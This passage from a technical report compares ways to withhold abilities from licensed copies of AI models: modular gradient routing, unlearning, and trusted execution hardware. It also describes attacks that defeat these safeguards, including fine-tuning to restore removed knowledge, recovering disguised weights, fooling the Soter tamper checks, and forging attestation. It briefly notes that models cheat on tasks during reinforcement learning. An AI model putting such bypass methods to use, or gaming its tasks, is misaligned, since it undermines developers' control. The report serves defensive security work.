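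The large shared core is important. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own block but has no such core. In Roland and colleagues' tests, DEMix learned even ordinary text poorly, apparently because each block had to learn basic language separately from a small amount of data.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss, but a given change in loss means different things for different subjects and model sizes. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. If s(ℓ) is the number of training steps after which the baseline reached loss ℓ on a subject, then:

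compute ratio = s(tested model's loss) / s(baseline's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means that the tested model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline. To find s(ℓ), they fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training and read it backward:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^−α

Suppose A is 8, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its loss is then 3.41 after 5,000 steps and 3.18 at the end. A copy with a loss of 3.41 on virology has a compute ratio of 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5.

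In this example, the copy's loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, so a compute ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that the copy answers half as many questions correctly. A compute ratio also doesn't directly show whether the copy meets the hospital's 15% ceiling on programming.

In experiments on children's stories with 26-million-parameter models, the restricted topics included meeting aliens. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised it on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. A developer therefore needs moderate values of both probabilities.

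### Removing virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and program code. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. Each subject had about 40 million tokens. Every module was a tenth as wide as the core block.

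Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- Data filtering, with a separate training run for each set of permissions.
- An adapter for each subject, trained on top of a model that had seen only the general data.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden subjects.

They tested five sets of permissions, one that included no restricted subject and four that included one each. They then ran the limited attack mentioned earlier, fine-tuning each model for up to 200 passes on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject. The table gives average compute ratios, based on figures from Roland and colleagues' project page.

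| Method | General text | Permitted subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its models recover nearly all of the baseline's ability, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that most of the cybersecurity unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

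GRAM comes much closer to filtering, and needs one training run instead of five. But fine-tuning brought its removed subjects back slightly further, to 0.63 compared with 0.58, a difference larger than the reported margins of error. This may be because the core learned something from restricted text. The model underneath the adapters was never trained on the restricted subjects, so it doesn't have this problem. A developer who wants to sell the hospital a single restricted subject could reasonably choose adapters.

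GRAM loses less performance than adapters when a customer has several permissions. Its ratio for virology was 0.99 with only the virology module switched on and 0.95 with all four modules on, while its ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. With all four adapters, the ratio for virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78, and the ratio for general text fell from 0.95 to 0.76. A developer with a tight limit on lost performance would still have to check GRAM's drop on general text.

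The averages combine subjects with very different ratios. When Roland and colleagues kept only the virology module, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The low ratio for Lisp is surprising because the general data contained plenty of code in other languages. For cybersecurity, by contrast, the core apparently learned from the general data most of what it needed to predict security papers. Filtering can't avoid this problem either. In the children's stories, a model trained without any stories labeled "bygone eras" still had a ratio of 0.90 on those stories.

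### When half the labels are missing

Filtering and GRAM both need labels, and a developer can't label trillions of tokens perfectly. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat unlabeled text as general text, so the filtered model still learned from unlabeled restricted text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabeled batch.

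When all four subjects were removed, the ratio averaged 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this to "absorption": once labeled papers have made the virology module good at virology, unlabeled virology papers also change mainly that module, so deleting it removes the knowledge from those papers too. They have not confirmed this explanation directly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found a similar advantage for a forerunner of GRAM in a model trained on Wikipedia. The forerunner gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either a narrow filter or one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science.

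GRAM lost much of its advantage when attacked with fine-tuning. Its ratio rose to 0.76, while the filtered model's stayed at 0.85. The core had evidently learned more about the restricted subjects than its performance at delivery showed. Also, the missing half of the labels was chosen at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as programs embedded in ordinary web pages.

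### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. The next table covers five of these sizes and gives the average ratio for the three removed subjects, before and after fine-tuning, when the model keeps only virology. The last column compares the attacker's 0.5 million tokens with the amount of text on each subject in the original training data.

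| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Attacker's text as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.54 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.2% |

GRAM stays close to filtering at every size, and both fall further behind the baseline on the removed subjects as models grow. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. A fixed limit on how well the hospital's model can program would therefore become harder to meet as the model grew, even while the ratio improved.

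The improvement after fine-tuning also partly reflects the attacker's fixed text budget. For the 50-million-parameter model, that budget was more than a fifth of the amount of text used in the original training, and the attacker fully restored the removed subjects. For the 5-billion-parameter model, it was a five-hundredth of the amount used in the original training.

GRAM's ratio for virology, the permitted subject, broke from the trend at 5 billion parameters, jumping to 1.51 compared with 1.01 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their training program. For the smaller GRAM models, the program added up gradients from several batches in a way that let general text dilute the modules' updates. To compensate, they showed the model restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data. They fixed the dilution for the 5-billion-parameter model but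 kept the extra exposure, so the module learned more than they intended.

A module that is too good at a permitted subject would not be a problem for the hospital. But the result means the largest comparison wasn't clean, and Roland and colleagues ran it only once. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the fix raised GRAM's ratio on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removed subjects almost unchanged, which supports their explanation.

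### Shipping a copy without the module

Suppose the developer trains a model with separate modules for medicine, law and programming. It sends the hospital the core and the medical module. If the hospital later buys the programming module, the developer sends it, and the hospital's software adds it to each layer. Roland and colleagues mention that developers could remove modules before an open-weight release, but they experimented only on models they kept themselves. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, also named modular training as a possibly promising safeguard for open weights. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, may never do so.

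Withholding a module gives the developer stronger control than suppressing an ability or locking it with a key. The hospital never received the programming module's weights, so it can't recover them by fine-tuning away a refusal, searching the model file, or breaking encryption after an advance in mathematics. Colluding with the law firm wouldn't get it the module either, because the law firm doesn't have it. The two could still combine their medical and legal modules and train the result on code, but nobody has tested whether starting from that combination would help them.

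GRAM's stronger control requires the developer to deliver a larger file whenever it grants a task. In the 5-billion-parameter model, that file is a module of 351 million weights, or about 700 megabytes at two bytes per weight. SecNeuron needs 694 bytes for the same purpose, and Tiered Language Models needs a key of a few hundred kilobytes at most. But a core and four modules cover all 16 possible sets of permissions, while filtering would need 16 complete models.

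Once the developer has shipped a module, it can't control that module any more than it can control other weights it has shipped. The hospital can keep the programming module after its permission ends. The software firm can give a copy of its module to the hospital, where it will work immediately because both have the same core. The developer could put a different fingerprint in each customer's module, which might help to trace a leak but would not undo it. As with SecNeuron, the developer can withdraw a permission only in the next version, in this case by training a new core that is incompatible with the old modules.

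Roland and colleagues found that multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 adjusts the ability smoothly, without affecting general text. A host could use this to grant partial access, but the developer can't ship a weakened module as a compromise because the hospital could set the number to 1.

### Overlapping subjects and missing tests

For the hospital's license, the developer would have to put all programming into a module, a much larger task than removing Lisp. Ordinary code made up 15% of the training data in the main experiment, about 60 times the share of each restricted subject. In the experiments on children's stories, GRAM still separated the topics when they made up 20% of the data, and with as many as 20 modules, but those models were tiny and the topics were simple.

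Medicine and programming also overlap, so the developer has to decide how to label material such as the statistical code in medical papers. Labeling it as programming may remove some medical ability from the hospital's copy, while labeling it as medicine may leave the copy with some ability to program. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap this much.

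The attack in the GRAM experiments was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text, and GRAM has not faced a comparable test. The experiments do include the right comparison, a model that never saw the subject and underwent the same fine-tuning. On that evidence, a GRAM copy is nearly as hard to retrain as a filtered one, but retraining it may still cost less than $100 when the text is freely available. For a large model, the hospital would probably have to pay much more to match the full model at programming.

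Roland and colleagues measured only loss, so they don't know how many working programs or correct virology answers a copy would produce. A small reduction in loss might matter little, or it might be enough to make a broken program run.

They also tested models straight after pretraining, but the hospital wants one that follows instructions. Instruction training usually includes programming examples, which could restore some of what the developer meant to withhold if they update the core. Filtering has passed a limited test of this kind. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, and the filtered ones still scored around chance on medical exams.

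Some evidence suggests that gradient routing can work at this later stage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes using it during reinforcement learning to confine cheating on tasks to a removable set of added weights, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Deleting those weights reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. A developer could try the same approach in instruction training, freezing the core during programming examples and sending the updates from those examples to the programming module.

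## Running the model in protected hardware on the deployer's machine

With every method so far, the hospital can inspect and retrain any part of the model it can use. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could prevent this. A TEE is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read, even with full control of the operating system. If the model ran inside one, the hospital would own the machine and hold the encrypted model file, but it could only send questions and receive answers, like a customer of a hosted service.

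### From an encrypted file to an answer

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the memory of the trusted execution environment (TEE) with keys the host's operating system never has, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory. It also produces a signed measurement of the software it loaded, a short code that changes if anyone changes the software. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so someone can check remotely what the machine is running, a process called attestation.

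A delivery to the hospital would then work as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights and a program for running them.
2. The hospital starts the program inside the TEE, and the processor signs a measurement of it. The signed report includes a random number that the developer has just chosen, so the hospital can't reuse an old report.
3. The developer compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.
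4. If they match, the developer sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

The hospital can still delete a permission check from the program, but the altered program has a different measurement, so the developer won't send it the key.

A TEE by itself only hides the weights. If the approved program answers every question, the hospital can use the model for programming as freely as it could use an ordinary copy. The developer has to write the task policy into the program, for example as a classifier that rejects programming requests or as one of Locket's refusal adapters. Locket failed on the hospital's machine because the hospital could detach the adapter, which a TEE prevents.

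The program also has to restrict fine-tuning. If it lets the hospital train the model on its own medical notes, it may also let the hospital train the model on code, which could undo a refusal in a few training steps.

The hospital could still search in private for wordings that fool the classifier. The program could limit this by shutting down after a hundred rejected requests, but if it saved the count to disk, the hospital could reset the count by restoring an earlier version of the file. A safer program would keep the count and the decryption key only in protected memory, and request the key from the developer again after every restart.

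### Fitting a model into a TEE

Older trusted execution environments (TEEs) have little memory and can't use the fast processors that language models need. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, describes three designs that address these limits. The TEE can run the whole model, run only the most sensitive parts, or pass disguised weights to a faster processor outside the TEE and correct the results.

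*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole model inside protected hardware. It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides a device into a normal side and a secure side and blocks the normal side from accessing the secure side's memory. The weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage, and only the secure side can obtain the key to decrypt them.

A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes, which is too much memory for a phone to reserve permanently. Reloading the model for each request can delay the first token by 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM shortens this delay by loading and decrypting later layers while it computes earlier ones, which works because the model always uses its layers in the same order. The secure side also temporarily uses the phone's AI accelerator through a driver of about 1,000 lines. The full driver, which has more than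 60,000 lines, stays on the normal side, where a bug in it can't expose the weights.

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on a small computer board, using four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. It took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected program that also loads the weights for each request, and it generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. On short chats, an unprotected program that kept the model in memory produced the first token several times faster, which means that much of the delay comes from loading the weights for each request to save memory.

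TZ-LLM addresses theft by someone who has taken over the device's operating system. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the memory and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so a hospital willing to open the device might read the weights from the memory chips.

Running only part of the model inside the TEE reduces the computational overhead. DarkneTZ, one of the systems in the survey, keeps the layers that reveal the most private information in the TEE and runs the others outside. Huang and colleagues report that TensorShield, which chooses individual blocks of weights to protect, protects a model almost as well as enclosing all of it and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE systems. But everything outside the TEE in the hospital's copy would remain open to inspection and retraining, so the hospital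 would be in much the same position as with SecNeuron.

### Computing with disguised weights

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Suppose one layer multiplies x = (1, 2) by a matrix W with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 0). The correct result is:

xW = (1×1 + 2×2, 1×3 + 2×0) = (5, 3)

The TEE can have an untrusted graphics processor do the multiplication without showing it W:

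1. The TEE doubles the first column, triples the second, and swaps them. The graphics processor receives the columns (9, 0) and (2, 4).
2. The graphics processor multiplies x by these columns and returns (9, 10).
3. The TEE swaps the two results back and divides them by 2 and 3, which gives (5, 3).

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the graphics processor does about 17 million multiplications for each token, while the trusted execution environment does 4,096 divisions and some reordering.

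The disguise is weak, though, because the column (2, 4) still points in the same direction as (1, 2). Many developers make their models by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most weights only slightly. If the public model has a column (1.1, 2), the deployer can match it to (2, 4) by noticing that they point in nearly the same direction.

ArrowCloak, published in 2025, tries to hide the directions too. It adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column:

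exposed column = p × original column + q × v

Let v be (4, 2), p be 2 and q be 3. The column (1, 2) becomes 2×(1, 2) + 3×(4, 2) = (14, 10), which points in a different direction. For the input x = (1, 2), the graphics processor returns 1×14 + 2×10 = 34. The TEE computes x·v = 8 once and uses it for every column. Here it subtracts 3×8 = 24 from 34 and halves the remaining 10 to get the correct result, 5.

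### Failures of the disguises

Three analyses published in 2026 broke schemes of this kind. In August, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that ArrowCloak cannot hide a whole matrix with one shared vector, v. Every column contains a multiple of v, so the exposed columns together reveal it. In tests on six combinations of model and task, including BERT and GPT-2 for judging sentiment, the attack recovered the correct order of at least 99.92% of the columns. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. On BERT, the whole attack took about 12 seconds.

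ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as solving "learning with errors", a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem, and that the numbers in it don't have the required random distribution. MOSAIC, a paper another team released on July 31, had also found a flaw in this argument.

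An obvious remedy is to use many secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT. The last column of the table compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Secret vectors | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
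| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But by then the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics processor, so the disguise has no purpose.

In September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, extended the criticism to a whole family of schemes. They showed that the published disguises they studied all have the form:

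exposed matrix = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a small number of entries, L adds multiples of a few shared vectors, D rescales the columns, and Π reorders them. All of these schemes rely on such changes to hide the columns' directions, but even all four together don't hide them well enough.

The tests covered five schemes and the combined form on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. One of the five, NNSplitter, keeps a set of secret weights in hardware. According to the survey, this set is only 0.002% of the weights, yet a copy without it is just 10% accurate. An attacker with the disguised weights and at most 1% of the original amount of training data built models that averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy. The same attacker reached 91.1% with the undisguised weights and 62.5% with only the public model.

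Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, in which each exposed column mixes two original columns and the rows are also mixed. It takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak and reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed against, but other researchers broke it about a year later.

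The August and September attacks work only if the attacker has the public model that the developer started from. A developer who trained a model from scratch and never published an earlier version would be safe from them, at least in their present form.

The February attack doesn't need a public model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied schemes in which the TEE adds random noise to the numbers it sends out. To remove the noise's effect from the result, the TEE would normally have to do another large multiplication. A faster version avoids this by preparing a few noise vectors in advance and mixing them differently for each question. Contrary to the scheme's assumption, these mixtures aren't as good as fresh noise, because every mixture of ten vectors stays within the same ten dimensions, out of more than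 14,000 in Llama 3 8B.

Saini and colleagues attacked a version of the TransLinkGuard scheme that uses prepared noise. Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. The 8B model has 32 layers, so a complete attack would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model was an exact replica that scored the same 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected original. Preparing more noise vectors only lengthened the attack in proportion, and mixing a random subset of them each time didn't stop it. Fresh noise would remove the flaw but put the large multiplication back into the TEE.

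Saini and colleagues also defeated Soter, a scheme meant to detect tampering. Soter mixes secret test inputs with the real ones to check whether the processor outside the protected hardware computes correctly. The researchers could tell the test inputs from the real ones, so an attacker could answer the tests correctly and alter everything else. A hospital might use this to make the model write programs it would otherwise refuse to write, without knowing any of the secret weights.

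### Confidential computing in data centers

In newer data-center hardware, the graphics processor has its own protected memory, so the weights don't need to be disguised. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes systems that protect the weights in the main processor, in the graphics processor, and on the connections between them. The developer checks a signed report for each kind of processor before trusting the machine.

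NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support in three generations of its chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and includes models that run on a customer's premises. The slowdown appears small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of an unprotected system's. This is a vendor's headline figure, and the slowdown for a particular model may differ.

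NVIDIA designed the system for cases much like the hospital's. It says the biggest risk for companies that supply models is that the owner of the infrastructure will steal the weights. In its published design, the developer controls the keys and releases them only after successful attestation. The customer decides which inputs enter, where the outputs go, and what the system may log. The hospital could therefore run the model without seeing its weights and still keep its patient records in the building.

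Companies already offer large models this way. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' own data centers, with confidential computing on Blackwell chips. Google Cloud lists Dell systems as suitable hardware. The published descriptions focus on keeping the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data secret, but The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that the hardware also protects the model from unauthorized access. On Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners*, an engineer at the voice company ElevenLabs describes using such hardware to let government, healthcare and finance customers run the company's models on their own servers.

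These products are sold mainly on secrecy for both sides. To stop the model from doing programming tasks, a developer would still have to add a task policy, and a customer who can fine-tune the model might train it to get around that policy.

### An owner with physical access

The main doubt about this hardware is whether it can resist attacks by its owner. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how current TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn secrets from the repetitions. Fixing this requires new hardware. An older consumer version of Intel's SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, so chip makers already know how to build a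 better defense.

An attack on a TEE can also compromise attestation. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies reports from Intel's TDX, the TEE for the main processor in many such systems. A hospital with this key could sign a report stating that the approved program was running in a TEE when the hospital was actually running an ordinary program. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong, and send the key that unlocks the weights. An uncompromised graphics processor might not help, because it takes its instructions from the main processor.

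Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only way to extract the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys.

Intel and AMD said that the physical attacks of 2025 fall outside the threat models of these products. Researchers who build on the hardware usually exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel and NVIDIA chips to attest to properties of AI models, excludes attacks that place devices on the memory connections or physically swap graphics processors.

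The exception is reasonable for a cloud provider because, as *TEE Anchor* notes, an attacker has to install the device on the machine itself, which is difficult in a guarded data center. But the hospital controls access to its own server room. The hardware therefore protects the developer's weights well against a curious administrator, but much less well against an institution that decides to attack its own machine and can hire someone with the skill to do it.

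The developer can make such an attack harder. It could require the hospital to keep the machine in a data center run by a company that both sides trust, or in a sealed cabinet that an inspector checks. It could also accept reports only from processors it has registered, which would stop the hospital from using a key extracted from somebody else's machine, but not one extracted from its own. If an attack succeeds even once, the hospital can copy the weights and run them anywhere.

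### Keys that expire

If the TEE is secure, the developer can revoke access to a copy already delivered, which none of the earlier methods allowed. The developer can issue each key for a limited period, such as a week. The approved program keeps the key only in protected memory and erases it when that period ends. To continue, the machine must pass attestation again, and the developer can refuse to renew the key or can remove programming from the list of permitted tasks. The hospital can't keep running the model from a saved copy of the file, because the copy is encrypted and the program never writes the key to disk.

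The hospital controls the machine's ordinary clock, so the program needs another way to measure the week. It could use a timer inside the processor that the host can't change. The developer could also limit the number of answers instead of the time. A hospital that asks about 2,000 questions a day could receive a key for 14,000 answers.

A longer-lasting key lets the hospital keep using the model through longer outages, but it also delays revocation. If the key lasts 30 days and the hospital has just renewed it, the hospital can work through a network failure of several weeks. But a permission that the developer withdraws the day after a renewal will stay in force for another 29 days. If the key lasts an hour, revocation takes effect within an hour, but an hour-long failure at the developer could leave doctors without the model.

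A hospital without an internet connection could still renew its key by having an employee carry the attestation report out on a memory stick and bring back the developer's reply. This is practical for monthly renewals but not for hourly ones.

Renewal doesn't have to reveal any questions or patient records, but it does tell the developer that the machine is in use, when it was last renewed, and which software it runs. If the limit is a number of answers, the developer can also tell roughly how busy the hospital is. The hospital could inspect the program before approving it and block all network traffic except the renewal messages.

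Some customers will object more to depending on the developer than to losing privacy. Anthropic told a court that it had no "kill switch" for Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but an expiring key would give the developer one. A defense ministry that fears its supplier might disable the model during a military operation would probably insist on a key that never expires, and the developer could then no longer revoke access.

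Expiry also can't disable a model that the hospital has trained on the original model's authorized answers, or weights that it extracted by breaking into the TEE even once.

### Combining a TEE with locked or missing parts

If a TEE contains the complete model, a hospital that breaks its protection gets every ability at once. The developer can limit the loss by also restricting what the TEE receives. The developer could send a file encrypted with SecNeuron and release only the medical keys, or send GRAM's core and medical module without the programming module.

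| What the developer delivers to the TEE | If the hospital breaks the TEE |
|---|---|
| The complete model, with a program that refuses programming requests | It has the complete model, including programming |
| A SecNeuron file and the medical keys | It has the medical and shared neurons, while those only for programming stay encrypted |
| GRAM's core and medical module | It has the core and the medical module, and would have to train a replacement for the programming module |

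In the last two cases, a successful attack gives the hospital the same access it would have had without a TEE. Leaving the module out is safer because the hospital then has nothing to decrypt.

As long as it isn't broken, the TEE prevents attacks that encryption and missing modules don't. The hospital can't fine-tune its copy on code unless the approved program allows it. The hospital and the law firm can't pool their parts of the model, because neither can extract its part from its TEE. The software firm can't pass its programming keys or module to the hospital, because they are inside the firm's own TEE. This matters especially for SecNeuron, whose keys are otherwise easy to leak. The developer can also end the firm's access to programming by letting its key expire.

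The hospital never had permission for programming, so its copy of the model lacks the programming module. This is the main barrier to using the model for programming, and the TEE mainly adds protection against retraining. The developer has to give the software firm the programming module, so only the TEE can stop the firm from copying the module or keeping it after the license ends.

The combination has more overhead than either method alone. The hospital needs recent data-center hardware and regular contact with the developer. With SecNeuron, the program would also have to find and decrypt its neurons again after every restart.

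If the firm's machine can hold the whole model in protected memory, running all of it there is better than running only the firm's programming module in a TEE and GRAM's core on ordinary hardware. Splitting the model this way might save money, because the module has far fewer weights than the core and might fit in a small TEE. But the firm could then record the module's inputs and outputs in every layer, for every token, and use them to train a replacement. This would probably be much easier than training one on the model's written answers. The failures of the disguised-weight schemes are another reason for caution about any design in which a small secret part works closely with a large exposed one.
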